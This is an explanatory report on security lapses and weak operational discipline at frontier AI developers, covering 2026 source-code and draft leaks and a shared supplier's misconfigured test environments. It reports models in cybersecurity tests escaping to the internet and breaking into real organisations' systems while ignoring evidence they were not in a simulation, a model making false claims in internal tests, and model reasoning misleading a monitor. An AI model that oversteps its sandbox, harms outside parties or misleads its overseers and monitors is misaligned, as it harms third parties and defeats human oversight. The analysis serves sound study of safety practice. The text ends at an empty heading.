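# Operational discipline and security lapses at frontier AI developers, and what regulation could require

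## What operational discipline means at an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. Much of the work that keeps their models and data safe is routine, such as setting the permissions on a file store and noticing when they are wrong. Operational discipline means doing routine safety and security work reliably, checking that it was done, and acting when it was not. In 2026 several leading developers leaked internal files, ran dangerous tests in environments that turned out not to be sealed, and missed signs that something had gone wrong. How far weak everyday practice explains those lapses, and what regulators could do about it, depends partly on what counts as a lapse of practice.

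In a minor case in March 2026, anyone who knew how to search an Anthropic data store could read a draft blog post about an unannounced model (Fortune, 2026). Nobody had broken in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, traced the exposure to a publishing tool that apparently made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error". That phrase could cover several failures, each needing a different remedy: forgetting to mark a file private, misunderstanding how the tool worked, choosing a poor tool, or not assigning anyone to check what outsiders could see.

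### What a developer has to protect and to contain

Draft announcements are the least of it. A developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can run it out of sight of the company that built it. Then there is source code, which can show a competitor how the company works and an intruder where to push, and there is user data, meaning whatever customers have typed or uploaded. These losses differ in how far a company can recover from them. A leaked plan goes stale in a few months, and engineers can rewrite exposed code, but nobody can call back a copied set of weights. Anthropic drew a line of this sort itself when it told Nolan that the exposed drafts had nothing to do with its AI systems or customer data. That is a fair point about the damage. It is a weaker one about the company's habits,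 since the same habit of checking settings protects the trivial store and the important one. (Different teams may well look after the two, so an open store of drafts is only modest evidence about how the company guards its weights.)

Developers also have to contain some of the models they test. Before a release, they test whether a model can do dangerous things. Testers can't see everything a model can do if it is trained to refuse harmful requests, so developers sometimes test a version with the refusals removed. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers lists "minimally guardrailed" versions among the things evaluators may need, as far as the model's security allows. Once the safeguards inside the model are removed, safety depends on the evaluation environment, or sandbox, which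 is the isolated computer system where the developer tests the model.

Protection means keeping outsiders out of a developer's systems, and containment means preventing the model from leaving them. The same network settings often serve both purposes, and the Code of Practice puts both under security. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that sign the Code must plan for at least non-state outside attackers and insider threats, and a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems counts as an insider.

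### Controls, and what discipline adds to them

A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a login page or a rule that two people must approve a test. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between precautions at the point of danger, the systems that keep those precautions in place, and the management that plans and monitors the systems. For a store of unpublished files, the precaution is the private setting, which takes seconds to change. A weekly scan from outside the company, looking for files that strangers can read, checks that the setting is still in place. Someone in management has to read the results and have the authority to close the store. Operational discipline is mostly a matter of running the scan and having that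 person review it.

Engineers call a system misconfigured when it has a setting that its owner did not intend or did not know about, whatever the cause. A publishing tool that exposes drafts is misconfigured whether an employee forgot a step, misunderstood the tool, or did not know the step existed. An evaluation environment with an unnoticed route to the internet is also misconfigured, and the consequences can be much worse because the people running the test believe that nothing the model does can reach anyone.

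A company can have good security technology and still lack operational discipline. The publishing tool in the Anthropic case had a private setting, and nothing suggests that the setting was faulty. HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death from a structure under construction. His employer had supplied harnesses but nowhere to attach them. Similarly, a company can have excellent monitoring software but nobody on duty to read its output.

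Model alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, is also a separate matter. A developer can leak the weights of an aligned model by leaving a server open, and may prevent a misaligned model from doing harm by sealing its environment. Anthropic told Nolan that its AI tools played no part in the exposure of the drafts, and if that is right, better alignment would not have prevented it. Both problems can contribute to the same incident during testing, when a model that takes unwanted actions finds a gap that somebody left open, and an investigator then has to explain both the action and the gap.

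Of the concepts related to operational discipline, written policy is the hardest to distinguish from it, because outsiders can read the policy but usually cannot see the practice. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Eleven contain measures to secure model weights, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve have some provision for accountability. Because METR compared documents, the counts show what companies undertook to do, not whether they did it. A rulebook alone can give an inspector a false picture of practice. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish their work on time if they followed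 all the rules, and 80% thought the rules existed mainly to pin blame.

### Slips, mistakes, violations and latent conditions

Most of the vocabulary for sorting such failures comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents in nuclear power, transport and medicine. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, divides human failures by what went wrong in the person's head. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, as when someone copying a telephone number swaps two digits. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what he meant to do, but the plan was wrong. HSE gives the example of an operator who knew that a tank took half an hour to fill. The pipe into it was now wider, and when the high-level alarm went off early, he ignored it because he thought the tank could not be full yet. The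 tank overflowed. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, as when a worker in a noisy workshop leaves off the required ear defenders. Sabotage is rare, and most people who break a rule at work are trying to get the job done.

These types of failure need different remedies. Even experienced, well-motivated people make slips, and HSE advises employers that training will not eliminate them, though better task design can make them rarer and less harmful. Training does help prevent mistakes. Violations call for supervision and for checking whether the rule is workable. Employers often confuse mistakes with violations, accusing people of breaking a safe procedure they never learned.

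If the employee who uploaded the draft announcement meant to mark the file private but forgot, that was a lapse. If they believed uploads were private by default, it was a mistake, and if they knew they had to mark the file private but skipped the step because they were in a hurry, it was a violation. The security specialists Nolan consulted thought forgetting was the most likely explanation. "Human error" can describe either a lapse or a mistake, so the term gives a regulator little useful information.

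Reason also distinguishes the act that sets off an accident from the circumstances that let it do damage. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) defines active failures as the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, which usually have an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing or procedure that lies dormant until someone's slip turns it into an incident. In one of HSE's examples, a road tanker driver had almost finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a telephone rang. He let it ring for five minutes, then closed the valves and went to answer it. When he came back, he drove off with the hose still connected. The pipework broke and about a tonne of liquid escaped. Forgetting the hose was the active failure. The latent condition was that the site had no device to stop a connected tanker from leaving, which would have remained a hazard even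 if this driver had remembered the hose.

Latent conditions, Reason insists, need not come from bad decisions. It makes sense for a web publishing tool to make files public by default, but that default becomes a hazard when staff start keeping unannounced plans in the tool and nobody revisits the setting. On this reading, leaving the draft announcement unmarked was an active failure, and the latent condition was the public default combined with the lack of any check that would have caught the error.

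*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) uses figures from an American nuclear industry body to examine how much latent conditions contribute to system failures. The body had found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events reported in 1983–84. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes and deficient design 33%, but operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Poor procedures or documentation accounted for 43% of the human performance problems, and failures to follow procedures accounted for 16%.

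I would not carry those percentages over to AI companies.

Nuclear plants of the 1980s had many layers of engineered defences, so a single operator's slip seldom caused an accident. James Reason expected that fewer latent faults would be enough to cause an accident in simpler systems, because they have fewer defences. A young software company may be closer to those systems than to a nuclear plant. The share of causes that investigators assign to management also depends on how far back they look.

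In 1990 Reason conceded that his idea of latent failures was far from a workable theory, and that it would fail if investigators could recognise such failures only after an accident. Ten years later he wrote with more confidence that organisations can find and fix them beforehand. Any system of inspection depends on that later claim being true. It is clearly true of a store of drafts left public by default, since anyone who looked at the settings could have seen the problem. Overwork, or a team's habit of dismissing alerts, is harder to identify before something goes wrong.

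### When the flaw was unknown

A developer can follow all its procedures and still suffer a breach. Its engineers may install updates promptly, check the settings, read the logs and seal the evaluation environment, but an attacker or a model under test may still get through by exploiting a flaw in a commercial program that even its maker didn't know about. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists among documented events that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

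The routine work was done and checked, so the breach is not a failure of discipline under the definition above. Calling it one would make "poor discipline" just another name for a bad outcome.

But one breached barrier is seldom enough to cause an accident. Reason divides error management into two tasks: limiting dangerous errors, and building systems that tolerate the errors that still occur and contain the damage. The second task applies to unknown flaws as much as to human slips, and most of it is routine work too. Engineers can keep the test network separate from the one that holds the weights, give each test only the passwords it needs, and rehearse their response to an alarm. HSE describes a chemist who swapped two figures while calculating the ingredients for a reaction, causing an explosion that destroyed the plant. Anyone might have made that slip, but nobody checked the calculation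 and the plant had no means of coping with a runaway reaction.

An incident caused by an unknown flaw is therefore still a failure of discipline if the company had no other safeguard behind the one that failed, or if nobody acted on an alarm. It is also a failure of discipline if the software's maker had published a fix and the company, unaware of the flaw, had not installed it. Following a bad procedure faithfully does not excuse the company if earlier near misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not) had already shown that the procedure was inadequate.

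A company's precautions should be judged against what it knew, and what it was relying on, before the breach. With hindsight, an investigator can always name one more layer that would have stopped a breach, but layers take time and money. They can also do harm, because, as Reason observed, elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. For AI developers, judging by prior knowledge is still a fairly demanding standard. Cyberattack is one of the threats that METR found most often in the published frameworks, and a company that tests a model because it might be good at finding software flaws should expect that it might find one in the test environment. The company could have planned for such a flaw even though nobody could expect it to know which one.

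### Which laws apply, and from when

Four sets of rules apply to these practices, and they cover slightly different companies. The three American statutes set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and add duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The entries for California and the EU follow Kodama and Chen. Those for New York come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Senate's statute page, which gives the effective date. For Illinois, the definitions come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and two law firms' summaries, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), agree on the staggered start.

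| Law | Who it covers | From what date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model at the 10²⁶ threshold; stricter tier for large developers | In force by January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; stricter tier for large developers; academic research at the state's accredited universities exempt | 1 January 2027 |
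| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold; stricter tier for large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act: developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Code: companies that signed it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Signatories expected to comply with the Code since August 2025; Commission enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |

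## Human error as an explanation: the leaks of March 2026

Anthropic blamed human error twice within a week in March 2026, first for a publicly accessible store of unpublished files and then for a release of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that exposed the product's source code. Claude Code had leaked in much the same way about a year earlier, which makes the second leak harder to attribute to one person's mistake.

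### An open store of drafts

On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were publicly accessible. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted the files at Fortune's request. He and Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, had found the material separately.

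Most of the leaked material was left over from old posts, such as banners and logos. One file's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and another file described a private retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house. The draft that made the news announced Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic believed posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. According to the draft, the company would offer the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software, giving them a head start on attackers. The leak revealed the model's existence but did not give outsiders access to it, so those organisations could still get their head start.

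Anthropic shut off public access to the store after Fortune told it of the problem. The public default on individual files may be only part of the explanation. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an outsider's reconstruction on a personal website, puts more weight on a setting for the whole content management system. By default, the software let anyone read a customer's published content without a password, because some customers build websites that fetch it that way. Anthropic's website did not, so the company did not need open access, but nobody had turned it off. Somebody then seems to have marked the draft as published before the website had a page to show it on. If so, the person handling the draft made a small slip, and whoever had configured the system, perhaps long before, was responsible for the larger omission.

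The same reconstruction dates the draft to 13 March, so strangers may have been able to read it for almost two weeks. Anthropic had apparently deleted the draft, but old versions kept by the software were still readable. The site's author emailed the company at 10 pm on 26 March, got a reply nine minutes later, and found the next morning that Anthropic now required a password for all access. This account comes from one person. If it is right, the company first removed the document that a journalist had asked about, and changed the underlying setting only after another outsider wrote in.

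### Half a million lines of source code

Claude Code is a program that developers install on their computers to write and run software using Anthropic's models. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages. Before a release, an automatic tool compresses the engineers' code by removing comments and shortening names. The tool can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. Version 2.1.88, which Anthropic published on 30 March, included its source map. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the map pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage.

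Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up according to the article *Inside Claude Code*, found the file and announced it on X the next day. Anthropic withdrew the release, but by then other developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times.

The leak exposed about 1,900 files containing over 512,000 lines of code. The code was for the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it does (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Paz thought that such details could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Competitors could also study dozens of features that looked finished but had not shipped. *Inside Claude Code* describes a test result in the files, in which a version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time,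 compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

To remove the leaked code, Anthropic sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, which began taking down a network of about 8,100 repositories (project folders), including some that held no leaked code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer lost his copy of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, said that this was unintentional, and the company cut its request back to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a repost of a PC Mag report. The security company Trend Micro found that within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were spreading malware through fake pages that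 promised the leaked code. They had been impersonating other software brands since February and added the leak as a new lure.

### What Anthropic changed after the 2025 leak

Nolan dates the earlier leak to February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic withdrew the software and took the code down. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) adds that the company also cleared the registry's stored copies, and that somebody still recovered the code from a text editor's undo history.

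In a March 2025 takedown notice, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove OpenAGI, a coding assistant whose author said he had built it from the extracted code and taken out the login. GitHub acted against the whole network of 15 repositories. If GitHub treated the 2026 notice the same way, a shortcut that had been reasonable for 15 repositories affected thousands of bystanders.

All of these steps dealt with code that had already leaked. None of the published accounts mentions a change to how Anthropic built or checked its releases. The company may have made one privately, but if so, it did not prevent the 2026 leak. Cherny's explanation of that leak, in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, implies that thirteen months after the first leak, the release process still depended on someone remembering a step.

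Sources disagree on how many times the source code has leaked. Axios counts two leaks, which is the safer number. CodePawl lists a third, around September 2025, without giving evidence, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) also calls the March leak "reportedly" the third.

Slightly more is known about the response in 2026. Cherny said that his team had made "a few improvements" to the automation and that more were coming. InfoQ noted in April that Anthropic had published no specific remedy beyond withdrawing the affected versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvements would catch the same error.

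### "Human error, not a security breach"

A spokesperson called the Claude Code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It was not a breach if a breach requires an intruder, since Shou downloaded something that Anthropic itself had published. But that is a narrow definition, because security also includes keeping information confidential, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation counts accidental disclosure of personal data as a breach. The distinction may not matter much to a customer deciding whether to trust a supplier. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted in Information Age (2026), cited the two leaks alongside recent service problems and advised buyers to make suppliers "demonstrate operational maturity".

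There are reasonable arguments for looking no further than human error. Anthropic had released many versions of Claude Code, presumably through much the same process, and most of them did not leak. The difference on 30 March was that somebody did not do a step correctly, and most people would call that kind of difference a cause. Explanations also have to stop somewhere. If the step should have been automatic, then someone decided to leave it manual or never considered automating it, and that was also a human error. Finally, people who do skilled work have a duty to take some care, and blaming only "the system" can leave nobody responsible.

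Safety scientists reject this explanation. James Reason contrasted a "person approach" to accidents, in which investigators look for the individual who erred, with a "system approach", in which they ask why the defences failed. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, treats human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in an organisation, and therefore as the starting point for an investigation. On their view, the omitted step was enough to cause a leak only because there was no other safeguard. If an automatic check had inspected the package before publication, the same omission would have led only to a failed release. People forget steps at some rate whatever their employer tells them, so a designer who puts one manual step between internal files and the public has in effect accepted that rate as the rate of leaks.

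Reason also observed that errors fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. The leaks fit that description fairly well. InfoQ reports that Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, generates source maps unless someone disables them. The content management system also made material public unless someone intervened. In both cases Anthropic relied on a person to undo a default, and outsiders noticed the result before the company did.

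Paz told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards on the Claude Code release. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. Anthropic's account clears the employee of breaking a rule, but it also implies that the safeguards were inadequate, because half a million lines went out while they were in operation.

Anthropic had already had a source map leak, so even judged only by what it knew beforehand, it should have had at least one ordinary precaution working. InfoQ lists three: excluding source maps from packages, explicitly listing the files that may be published, and doing a trial run that displays a package's contents before publishing it.

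Cherny took the system approach, writing on X that a leak is "never an individual's fault" and blaming "the process, the culture, or the infra". Lean Blog (2026), a site on management, praised him for this and for not firing anyone, arguing that human error is "a description, not a diagnosis" and that firing the employee would have left the manual step in place. It also claims that punishment leads people to hide mistakes, and that hospitals that punish nurses for medication errors get fewer reports but no fewer errors. It gives no figures, though the mechanism is plausible. Not punishing the employee does not by itself fix anything, and it leaves open whether the managers who ran the process after the 2025 leak should be held accountable.

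### When a slip is cheap

A more practical defence of Anthropic is that the leak did little harm, and that a sensible company does not build safeguards against every small error. Savchenko argues in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years* that anyone could already read most of what mattered. Every release of Claude Code contained the whole program in a single compressed file of 13 megabytes. The logic was still readable, as were roughly 148,000 pieces of text, including Anthropic's instructions to the model. Another developer had published a readable reconstruction months earlier. Savchenko acknowledges that the source map added the engineers' comments, the original layout of 1,884 files and the code names of unreleased features. He sells a tool for disguising code, so he has a commercial reason to tell companies that compression does not protect theirs. InfoQ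 agreed that the compressed code had always been accessible but considered the release of the annotated original a different level of exposure.

Cherny said that this particular step should have been better automated, so a related defence of manual steps does not help much here. Cutover, a software company, points out on its blog that a manual step can be a deliberate choice, because on some tasks a slow and fallible person is still safer than a fast machine that makes errors without warning.

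A company is right to check trivial uploads less carefully than its model weights, since checking everything equally would waste effort and probably teach staff to ignore the checks. But the harm from a slip has to be weighed against the effort of preventing it, and automatically inspecting a package's contents takes very little effort. The leak also harmed people outside the company, including those who downloaded malware from the fake pages and developers whose legitimate repositories GitHub removed. Anthropic has only weak reasons to count their losses, which is the usual economic case for some outside rule.

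### What a second check buys

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a company publishes 250 releases, and that before each one an employee checks the package for internal files. If this manual check has a 1 in 500 chance of failing each time, and every failure causes a leak, the chance of no leaks across all 250 releases is (499/500)²⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39%, even though an employee who gets a routine task right 99.8% of the time is doing well.

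A second check that misses one error in 50 would be much less reliable than the first, but it only has to catch the errors that the first misses. If the two checks are independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely, a release leaks with probability 1/500 × 1/50, or 1 in 25,000. Over 250 releases, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 1%.

Almost all of that gain depends on independence. Suppose that some share *c* of the first check's failures have a cause that defeats the second check as well. The chance of a leak in each release is then 1/500 × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/50), which gives these results:

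| Share of first-check failures that also defeat the second check | Chance of a leak per release | Chance of at least one leak in 250 releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| 10% | about 1 in 4,200 | 6% |
| 50% | about 1 in 980 | 23% |
| All | 1 in 500 | 39% |

If every failure has a cause that defeats both checks, two checks protect the company no better than one. Even if only 10% of failures have such a shared cause, a leak is nearly six times as likely as it would be if the checks failed independently.

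Two reviewers' mistakes can easily share a cause. They may work from the same checklist, and if it omits source maps, both will pass a package that contains one. They may both believe that the build tool does not produce such files. The second reviewer may only glance at the package because a careful colleague has already checked it, and the first may be less careful knowing that someone else will check it later.

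NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* quotes Cherny as saying that Anthropic's answer was to find ways to go faster instead of adding process, through "more automation & claude checking the results". An AI model does not get bored by repetitive checks, which removes one common cause of human error, but its check may not be independent. If Claude reviews a package against the same list that the automation used to build it, neither will catch anything missing from the list. Claude may also miss an error if it wrote the packaging script, because its review may rely on the same assumptions. A safer second check would be to download the finished package as an outsider would and look for anything the company had not approved for release.

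The invented numbers also allow a rough estimate of whether a second check is worth its cost. Over 250 releases, the company expects 0.5 leaks with one check and 0.01 with two independent checks, so the second check prevents 0.49 leaks on average. If it takes ten minutes of an engineer's time per release, worth $25, it costs $6,250 in total and pays for itself if a leak costs more than about $12,800. Few leaks at a large AI developer would cost less than that, counting the hours spent on takedown notices. A script that does the same job as the engineer would cost less.

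### Similar exposures at other developers

Anthropic is not unusual in this. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and any visitor could have read the database or taken control of it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. This was worse than either of Anthropic's leaks in March because it exposed users, who had no say in how the company set up its systems.

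A few months later the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published code on GitHub containing a key to private models, some of them apparently adapted for SpaceX and Tesla. A company that scans public code for such keys had warned the employee almost two months earlier, but the key still worked. In July 2025 Krebs reported that a US government employee had published a second xAI key in a similar way.

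These cases are weak evidence of how often AI developers leak information, or of whether they are worse than other software companies. Security researchers look for leaks at well-known companies, and the public hears only about what they find. Savchenko says his scanner found internal addresses in the public code of GitHub's website, but that finding got no headlines.

Second checks can fail too, as an older case at Microsoft shows. In 2023 Wiz reported that the company's AI researchers, meaning to share some training material on GitHub, had mistakenly published a link that opened an entire storage account. The account contained 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages, and the link allowed visitors to change and delete files. Microsoft had a scanner that looked for exposed credentials in public code. The company said afterwards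 that the scanner had flagged the link, but that the finding had been marked as a false positive.

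## Mistaken assumptions between a developer and its suppliers

Frontier developers often hire outside firms to build tests for their models. Each side can then assume the other has secured a boundary, such as the block between a test machine and the internet, while neither tests it. The boundary can fail without anyone attacking it. In a hack of a supplier, by contrast, an intruder defeats protections that the supplier knew it needed. A developer can find a faulty boundary by testing it, but it can seldom tell from outside that someone is about to hack its supplier.

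### The tests that Anthropic believed were sealed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the tests. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find hidden information by breaking into machines on a simulated network. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

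Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which involved six runs and went back to April. It informed Irregular on 27 July. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic, Irregular and at least two of the organisations had therefore missed the problem for about three months.

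Anthropic also called the fault a "misconfiguration", which is slightly different from a misunderstanding. If there was a misunderstanding, Irregular may have meant the machines to be online while Anthropic wrote its prompts assuming they were offline. If there was only a misconfiguration, both companies wanted the connection closed and somebody left it open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that realistic tests sometimes need it. A firm that runs some tests online and others offline could easily mix them up. Neither company explained in its account which of them was supposed to close the connection.

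Irregular argued that the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figures, about 1 run in 23,500, are consistent with that. Reading a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have given only about a 6% chance of finding any of the six incidents. But the internet connection was a fault in the test environment whether or not a model used it, and a short program on the test machine that tried to load a public web page would have found it in seconds. Anthropic conceded that carefully checking internet access before the tests and monitoring them live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

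Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It qualified that view after a fuller analysis, concluding that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation is therefore the more dependable place to intervene, at least until developers can predict such behaviour before a test.

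### The incident that the first review missed

The first review, which used an AI agent to search the transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular had built that test too. This moved the earliest known incident from about three months before the July review to about six.

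Four incidents were now known, so the first review had found at most three-quarters of the total. The share would be lower if every search had missed some incidents. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

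That is fairly reassuring, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about one time in 16. But the calculation assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to find as known ones, and the people who designed the second search already knew about the four. Claude, which reviewed the transcripts, could also be misled by the reasoning in them. When Anthropic tried some new monitoring tools on the old transcripts, the tools missed one of the incidents because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. METR's investigation should be a better check, because METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic's employees.

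### One supplier, four developers

Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August, and Meta disclosed a similar incident the next day. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular described it as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported.

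Google's case came out last. On 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, the company confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). Google had known since the end of July but felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026)). It reasoned that Gemini had stopped on its own in each case, so the safety checks had worked (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)). This may be a fair defence of the model, but it does not cover the test environment, which had failed before Gemini did anything.

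Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents are about managing suppliers because they involved one faulty test environment, and would be about what the models can do if four developers had separately lost control of them. This is mostly right, but the article dates all the incidents to May, although Anthropic's began in January.

Customers are also responsible for managing their suppliers. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter of 7 August which isolation standards applied to the test, whether staff had followed them, and whether anyone at Meta had monitored it in real time. Meta could have set standards, followed them and monitored the test however badly Irregular performed. Anthropic was more accommodating and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

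For these tests, all four developers depended on one firm's network settings. An outsider might have counted four separate safeguards against a model getting out of a test, because the developers compete and have separate security teams. In an example with invented numbers, a testing firm has a 5% chance each year of leaving a connection open. If four developers use four firms whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19%, and the chance that all four are is 1 in 160,000. If they share a firm, both chances are 5%. The average number of developers affected is the same either way, but sharing a firm makes it far more likely that all four are affected at once.

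Sharing a supplier also has an advantage. Anthropic's review led to warnings for the other three developers within about a week, whereas with four unconnected suppliers it might have taken four separate discoveries. Developers could keep a good supplier and still regain some independence by each testing the connection themselves, as a second check on the supplier's work. Nothing published suggests that any of the four found the fault before Anthropic's review.

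### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's August post focuses on one scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee reach data at a fictional medium-sized company. The company's invented name matched a real internet domain, which Irregular's background check had missed. Some models could not tell the two companies apart and targeted the real one. Irregular said the faults had been fixed, and that it would document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers and recheck its tests before every run.

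The matching name was the lesser fault, because a fictional company can share a real company's name harmlessly if the test machine cannot reach the real one. Rechecking names is sensible, but the plan to document the set-up addresses the more serious problem. The plan also suggests that the companies had no adequate shared record before.

Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name, which implied a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. He also objected that the post gave no dates and named no one responsible for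 the repairs, which left outsiders with nothing to verify.

Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had already declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected. A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google confirmed its case five weeks after that. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and a supplier that names clients without permission is likely to lose some of them. Still, readers of the August post could not tell that a fourth developer was involved.

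Irregular faced some real difficulties. Customers typically want results from thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours, and ordinary monitoring software is of limited use because cybersecurity tests deliberately include many attacks. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec replied in The Record that a testing firm should have solved that problem before selling the service. The attacks also mainly make it harder to judge what a model is doing, and traffic leaving a network that should have no way out is suspicious regardless.

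### When a supplier is hacked

The other kind of supplier failure is a breach of the supplier's own systems. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had entered the systems of Mixpanel, a company that analyses website use, and copied data about some of the customers who build software on OpenAI's models. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems or obtain passwords or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

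In this case it was clear who should guard Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI could not have prevented the theft by testing a connection, but it could control how much data it sent. A company can study how people move around a website without giving the supplier their names and email addresses, which then could not be stolen from the supplier. A contract could also have set a deadline for passing on details of a breach. By OpenAI's account, Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and handed over the affected data on 25 November. During those sixteen days, a criminal could have been using customers' addresses to send them fraudulent emails.

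### What banks and cloud firms do about it

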